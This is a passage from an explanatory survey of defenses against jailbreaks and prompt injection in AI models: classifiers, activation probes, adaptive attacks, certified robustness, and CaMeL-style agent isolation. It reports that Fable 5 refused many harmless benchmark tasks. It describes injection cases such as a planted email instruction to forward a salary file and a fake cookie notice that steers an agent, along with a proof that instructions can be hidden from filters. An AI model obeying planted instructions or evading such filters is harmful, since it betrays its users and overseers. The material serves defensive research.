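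With this training, the success rate of newly trained jailbreak attackers fell to near zero on three of the five models. When the researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended version that concluded it should comply, the defended model still refused. Prompt injection was harder to stop. A trained attacker still succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-oss-20b, and the defense largely failed on a small Gemma model.

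A developer pays for adversarial training once, but for longer reasoning on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using longer reasoning when the stakes are high. An agent could reason briefly while reading a web page and at length before sending money, provided an attacker hasn't already taken control of what it reasons about.

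## Filters placed around a language model

A developer can also leave a model as it is and put other programs around it. An input filter reads each prompt before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. If either filter flags something, the system blocks the exchange. An attacker therefore has to get past the filters as well as the model's own training to refuse.

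Most filters are classifiers, often smaller language models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A developer can retrain them for a new danger without changing the main model. But filters add computation and sometimes block legitimate questions. They are also neural networks, so an attacker can search for inputs that they misclassify.

### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains its filters. The process starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows high-school chemistry and questions about household products. The rest of the process has four steps:

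1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests in every category and answers them.
2. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, and a language model writes new attacks based on known jailbreaks.
4. The developer adds a large pool of harmless text and fine-tunes language models on the whole collection.

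Chatbots show their answers word by word, so an output filter that waited for the end would delay every reply. Anthropic's filter instead predicts after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t_T* and a label *y*, training reduces

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} L\big(y,\;p(\text{harmful}\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big)$$

plus a term that keeps the filter good at predicting text. If the predicted probability passes a threshold, the system stops the answer at that point.

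Filters trained to catch jailbreaks improve with scale. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from five sizes of Claude 3 model, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. More training examples also helped. These results fit the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, although the test used a fixed set of attacks rather than adapting them to each filter.

### The first public test

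Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all requests in a dangerous area. The attacks targeted ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

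None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. No report answered more than five in full detail, and the best participant answered six across several reports. Many of the partial successes exploited the grading, for example by producing very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a weapon takes many steps to make. Suppose there are ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry or look elsewhere for a missing step, so this calculation only illustrates why partial protection may still be valuable.

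The prototype was far too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. Anthropic tested that approach on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters. But the team used its jailbreak dataset to set the filters' thresholds, which may have made the filters look more effective than they are. Nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version either, so the best evidence of robustness still came from the impractical prototype.

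### A cheaper filter that reads the model's activations

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to the older design but raised its blocking thresholds so that it refused few enough requests for practical use. This time attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. The prototype's strictness was evidently part of the reason attackers had found none in 2025.

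One weakness was that each filter checked only half of the exchange. Anthropic explains that an answer written in code words can look harmless by itself but not beside the prompt that set up the code. The researchers therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

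The researchers' solution was to screen all traffic with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

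Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is tricky. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give those opening words a 50% chance of harm. To prevent this, the researchers average the probe's score *z* over 16 tokens and weight the loss at token *t* by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

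where *z̄* is the averaged score and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Most of the weight falls where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large penalty.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and classifier make different mistakes. The table compares it with the earlier designs. A break is "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

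| System | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk breaks | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break but no universal jailbreak. The system refused about one in 2,000 requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower.

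The saving in compute is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. The bounty program's participants also weren't the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system.

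### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection more thoroughly than most published defenses have been tested. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defense. They used gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

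| Kind of defense | Number tested | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Success rates of 95% or more |
| Training on existing attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three and 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden tests for injected instructions | 2 | 95% for one; the other let attackers redirect the model to a different task, with over 80% accuracy |

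The old and new results differed mostly because of how the defenses were tested. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed against 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Developers often test against published attack prompts, which were written to beat earlier models. A defense can learn to recognize those prompts without becoming much harder to break, as KataGo did with the rings in its training games.

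Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate is weak evidence of security unless the defense has faced serious adaptive attacks, and that even the failure of such attacks doesn't prove it secure. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every case. Automatic graders can also be fooled, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

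The study did not test Anthropic's filters, and its results don't carry over to them directly. Three of the four filters it did test were small classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of language model, and the attacker received each filter's confidence score as feedback. The study also did not tightly limit the attacker's compute. It shows that a determined attacker can beat these defenses, but not how much the defenses slow attackers down. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Developers can also restrict what an agent has permission to do.

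### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to break a system. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak.

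This comparison covers only two models, and the ten-minute figure partly reflects a failure to fix a known problem. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent models. Progress was also slower outside biology, and slower still for open-weight models, whose users can turn off any filter and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

AISI attributes the differences mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards rather than to capability. This is consistent with the weak correlation in its competition with Gray Swan. The gains in biology followed extra safety training, real-time filters and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Greater capability can make a filtered system easier to attack if the model can process a language or code that a weaker filter cannot.

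In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported what AISI believes was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had previously spent over 3,700 hours on the classifiers and completely broken them only once. The automated attack took months to develop and sends hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the filters flag. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which could lead a company to ban the attacker's account. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections before the paper was published.

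That spring, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI compared the costs of attacking four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. All four were among the leading models of mid-2026, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The $14,000 figure is only a lower limit on the cost of breaking the two more resistant systems, and many criminal groups could spend more than that.

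### A cryptographic limit on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some filters can't catch every harmful prompt, though better engineering might keep making filters harder to evade. Its main theorem is that for any source of sufficiently varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

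In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction in ordinary-looking text. A program that writes text uses random bits to make choices, such as which of several likely words comes next. The attacker replaces those bits with an encrypted instruction and a puzzle whose solution lets the model decrypt it. The replacement bits also look random, so the text looks like any other harmless prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

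The puzzle has to be quick to create but slow to solve. Ball and colleagues use a "time-lock puzzle" based on

$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where *p* and *q* are secret primes and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, the only known method is to square *r* and take the remainder, *t* times in a row. Someone who knows them can first reduce the exponent by taking its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

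For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring *r* ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. The shortcut divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is also 16. When *n* is hundreds of digits long and *t* is a billion, the shortcut takes at most a few thousand steps, while the solver needs a billion. A filter that runs much faster than the model therefore can't detect an instruction that the model has enough compute to read.

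The theorem assumes that such puzzles really are slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers consider this plausible but have not proved it. The theorem also leaves several kinds of protection open:

- **Filters for ordinary models.** The proof constructs one model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior is contrived, though they point out that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.
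- **Filters about as powerful as the model.** Ball and colleagues object that a developer could then use the filter instead of the model, and would still have to make the filter safe. But a company worried about misuse might reasonably run a second copy of its model just to check the first.
- **Filters that read the model's internals.** Anthropic's probe does this, so the theorem does not cover it. A probe could in principle react when the model decrypts an instruction.
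- **Filters that read the answer.** If the model replies in plain language, an output filter may recognize the harm even though the prompt looked innocent.

A second theorem covers output filters, including some that use more compute than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer is harmful. That assumption fits a business plan with a subtle, damaging flaw better than it fits instructions for a weapon, which an expert can recognize. Two further theorems show that if the model has a secret key and helps the attacker, no practical prompt filter is enough, whether it is faster or slower than the model.

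The results give reason to doubt that a small filter can keep protecting a model as it grows more powerful, unless the filter grows too or has access to the model's internal workings. The institute's example of a code that only the stronger model understands is a simple, practical version of this problem. The results don't show that filters for today's chatbots are useless, or that attackers can easily find prompts like those in the proof.

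### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government issued a directive restricting it on June 12. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government acted because of a reported cybersecurity jailbreak. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version available to trusted organizations. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

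Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). There was no agreed way to settle this, because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trick that gets one mildly improper answer to a method that removes nearly all of a model's safeguards.

After the suspension, Anthropic explained how Fable 5's filters divide cybersecurity requests. The filters are meant to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and also high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They are meant to allow harmless work, such as fixing known bugs. Because harmless requests are hard to distinguish from the others, Anthropic also blocks many that are probably safe. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the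 filters would refuse more harmless requests so that they would miss fewer attacks.

Anthropic also proposed a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools that attackers already have,
- how many different tasks it works on,
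- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack,
- how easily attackers can find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

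By this measure, a jailbreak is more serious the further the model's capabilities exceed those of other available tools. A filter that is good enough for one generation of models may therefore not be good enough for the next, even if it stops the same share of attacks. Scoring also requires judgment, and a developer has an interest in rating its own failures as mild. The draft limits this a little by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it.

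## Guarantees: certified robustness and systems that limit what an attack can do

Adversarial training, longer reasoning and filters work only if a neural network can handle the attack it faces, and attackers keep finding new attacks. Two other approaches offer narrow guarantees that don't depend on which attack is used. Certified robustness is a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. Secure agent design limits what attackers can do when they fool a language model, on the assumption that they sometimes will.

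### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each color value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier would give the top label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority label stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

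$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the guaranteed radius, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), is about 0.64. This formula assumes the worst case, in which all the other copies get the same label. If the runner-up label had only 5% of the copies, the full formula would give a radius of 0.73.

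The guarantee works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a change of length *r* lowers the top label's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *x*. In the example, a change of 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the majority may flip. The proof uses no fact about the classifier except *p*, so it applies to networks of any size, and extra compute doesn't help an attacker within the radius.

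Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the standard procedure estimates *p* from a sample. The procedure, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and uses a cautious lower estimate of *p*. It gives no answer if that estimate is 50% or less, and it has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

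This takes a lot of inference-time compute, and the largest radius it can certify grows slowly as compute increases. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies at most about 3.8σ.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p* but makes pictures harder to recognize. Newer versions first clean each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, so that an ordinary pretrained classifier can do the voting. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The cleaning also introduces errors, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy by training the classifier to tolerate them.

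### Networks whose output changes slowly

Another way to get a certificate is to build a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz, after the Lipschitz constant in the law of robustness:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\|x-x'\|$$

If the top label's score exceeds every other score by a margin *m*, no change shorter than *m*/√2 can alter the label. The margin is divided by √2 because an attack can lower one score while raising another. For example, a margin of 0.5 protects the label against any change shorter than about 0.35. One run of the network gives both the label and the certificate, without sampling or any chance of error.

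Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is intractable in general, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers multiply the limits for each layer instead. If each of 32 layers can double the size of a change, the product is over 4 billion, even if the whole network never magnifies anything that much. A certificate based on that number would be worthless, so designers use layers that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, which keeps the product at 1.

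### How certified accuracy grows with data and size

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same total compute for each. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). More compute on the same data helped much less, and its benefit leveled off.

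The networks were large enough for the data they had. One certified nearly all its training images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. Prach and Lampert also built one architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function, but they had not found a way to get both.

They also proved that robust learning can require far more data than the √*d* increase in Schmidt's example. Imagine pictures with 22 clear pixels, each black or white, and one faint pixel. A random table assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations of clear pixels, and the faint pixel repeats the label. An ordinary classifier can use the faint pixel and be right every time. A robust one needs the table, and 50,000 examples cover only about 1% of it. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no training method could find it from that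 much data.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest 1-Lipschitz networks so far. They made billion-parameter networks practical by adjusting the rotation layers directly during training. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| Parameters | Synthetic training images | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, radius 0.14 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
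| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network did worse at the larger radius because it overfitted the training data. Adding synthetic images raised its score at that radius by 11.6 points, which supports Prach and Lampert's view that data is the main constraint.

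On 400 classes of ImageNet, widening the network from about 64 million parameters to 1 billion raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added just under 2 points, with no sign of leveling off. Making the network deeper stopped helping at around 64 layers.

On the full ImageNet, a network with 2 billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at the small radius of 0.14, and a version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%. The first figure is only slightly above the 40.7% that an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached with the help of synthetic images, which the larger network did not use. The guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy on unattacked images. The 2-billion-parameter network labels only 57.0% of them correctly, or 41.0% when trained for the larger radius.

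### What a certificate leaves out

The certified radii are small. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two-thirds of one level out of 255. The usual test of adversarial training lets every value shift by up to 8 levels, for a total length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as much. The certified 81.7% therefore doesn't show that these networks are more robust than the adversarially trained record holder, which scores 75.28% on the harder test. However, no future attack can lower the certified figure.

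A certificate also covers only one kind of change. A person would barely notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by a few pixels, but the shift can change many color values a lot, which takes the image far outside the radius. The guarantee doesn't apply to such images, even if the network classifies them correctly.

Text is even harder to certify, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between prompts. A proof might cover every way of adding ten tokens to a request, but it wouldn't cover a persuasion attack that rewrites the whole request. A chatbot's answer also has no single correct label for a certificate to hold fixed. Certificates have therefore done little so far to protect language models against free-form attacks.

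### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

For agents, developers can make guarantees about actions instead of answers. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. A planner arranges actions without ever reading untrusted text, and a reader handles that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, carries out the plan.

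Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's emails and send the summary to their manager. One email contains a planted instruction to forward a salary file to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email also chooses the next action, so it might forward the file. With CaMeL, the task runs as follows:

1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, passes them to the reader for a summary, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary.
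2. The interpreter fetches the emails and tags them with where they came from and who may read them. The planner never sees their contents.
3. The reader writes the summary. The planted instruction may fool it, but the most it can do is return a misleading summary.
4. The interpreter checks the tags against the developer's security rules and sends the summary. No line of the program forwards a file, so the salary file stays where it is.

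The tags matter more when the task includes forwarding a file. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email, the plan has to include that step, and an attacker who can alter the email can change the address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's tags follow data through every step for this reason. A rule can then block the message because the new address is not among the report's permitted readers. Separating the two models is not enough without that rule, which someone has to write.

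### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, by dividing the tools among specialized agents.

Giving each agent its own CaMeL did not stop every attack. In one task, the user asked for feedback to be sent to the owners of two websites, one of which contained planted instructions. The coordinating agent's program pasted text from that site into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent sent a malicious link to someone else. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

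| Model | Tasks solved, no CaMeL | Tasks solved, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks solved, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
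| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. The defense made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less useful, but had a smaller effect on the two strongest models. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

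On a second benchmark, which involves industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 8 points and Fable 5's by about 20, although the two had done almost equally well without it. Stronger models tend to lose less, but capability is clearly not the only factor.

Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after seeing a result, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance.

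No attack in the table worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for this model CaMeL seems to have a large downside and no benefit. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness. A stronger attack might fool GPT-5.5 directly, but it still could not add a step to a CaMeL plan.

### Letting the planner see some of the data

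Some tasks require an agent to take instructions from data. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, nobody can write the full plan without reading the list.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time and can see trusted results, while the system hides untrusted ones in variables. If the planner reads something untrusted, from then on the rules block consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address. The planner can also query a separate model for an answer in a restricted format, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

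With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Without the rules, practical attacks still worked, so FIDES depends on someone writing good rules.

Checking one action at a time can miss problems in the plan as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software maps the possible sequences of steps and tests them against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds a violation, it returns the offending sequence to the planner for repair. The check treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

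### Agents that operate a computer

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies advance planning to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Because such an agent can't know what will appear, the planner writes branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

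They report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but reaching that figure requires picking out the successful attempt from five. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, the isolated version solved 62 within five attempts and 31 on the first.

The planner affected these results far more than the model that reads the screen. On 60 tasks, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reader with Claude raised the success rate within five attempts only from 65.0% to 68.3%. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the next best solved 10. Weaker planners often omitted a branch for something unexpected.

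Long plans also give attackers more existing branches to exploit. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed its own plan for closing such notices and ended up on the attacker's website. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the reader report the wrong place to click, and a second model that checked the reader's answers didn't catch the error. Small pixel changes can therefore still fool image models, but an attacker can use them only to choose among actions the planner has already written.

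The interpreter can also have flaws, and the guarantee holds only as far as the software enforces it correctly. Suppose a program starts with "urgent = no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the value stays "no", it reveals that the email mentions no deadline, but CaMeL may leave it tagged as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this problem.

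### Comparison with adversarial training

Certificates and isolation remove the uncertainty about what a retrained attacker could do, but only for a limited set of attacks. They can be combined with adversarial training, which could make CaMeL's reader less likely to produce a false summary or misread a screen.

A stronger underlying model helps each method differently. Randomized smoothing can use a better pretrained classifier as soon as one is available. Slow-changing networks need their own architecture and training, so they gain from more data and parameters but can't use the best ordinary model as is. With CaMeL, a stronger planner mainly makes the agent more useful, because the ban on new actions applies equally to weak and strong models. CaMeL also treats the model as a black box, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain.

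Adversarial training has usually reduced usefulness less than certification or isolation has. Certified ImageNet networks and isolated agents both lose a lot of usefulness, although the agents' losses seem to be shrinking as planners improve. An organization might reasonably accept that loss for an agent that handles payments, but not for one that only summarizes public web pages.

### Why isolation does little against jailbreaks

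Isolation needs a trusted source for the plan, and CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user as that source. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the harmful request goes straight to the planner, and only the planner's training can make it refuse. If the user wants dangerous information, the answer is the harm, so restricting tools doesn't prevent it.

Security rules can still limit what a malicious user does through an agent. A company could forbid its agent from sending customer records outside the company, whoever asks. But a developer can't use such a rule to distinguish a legitimate chemistry question from a harmful one in disguise, so they also need safety training and filters.

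A user can also defeat the separation by accident. If someone copies a suspicious email into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it, the instructions planted in the email become part of the trusted request, and the planner reads them.
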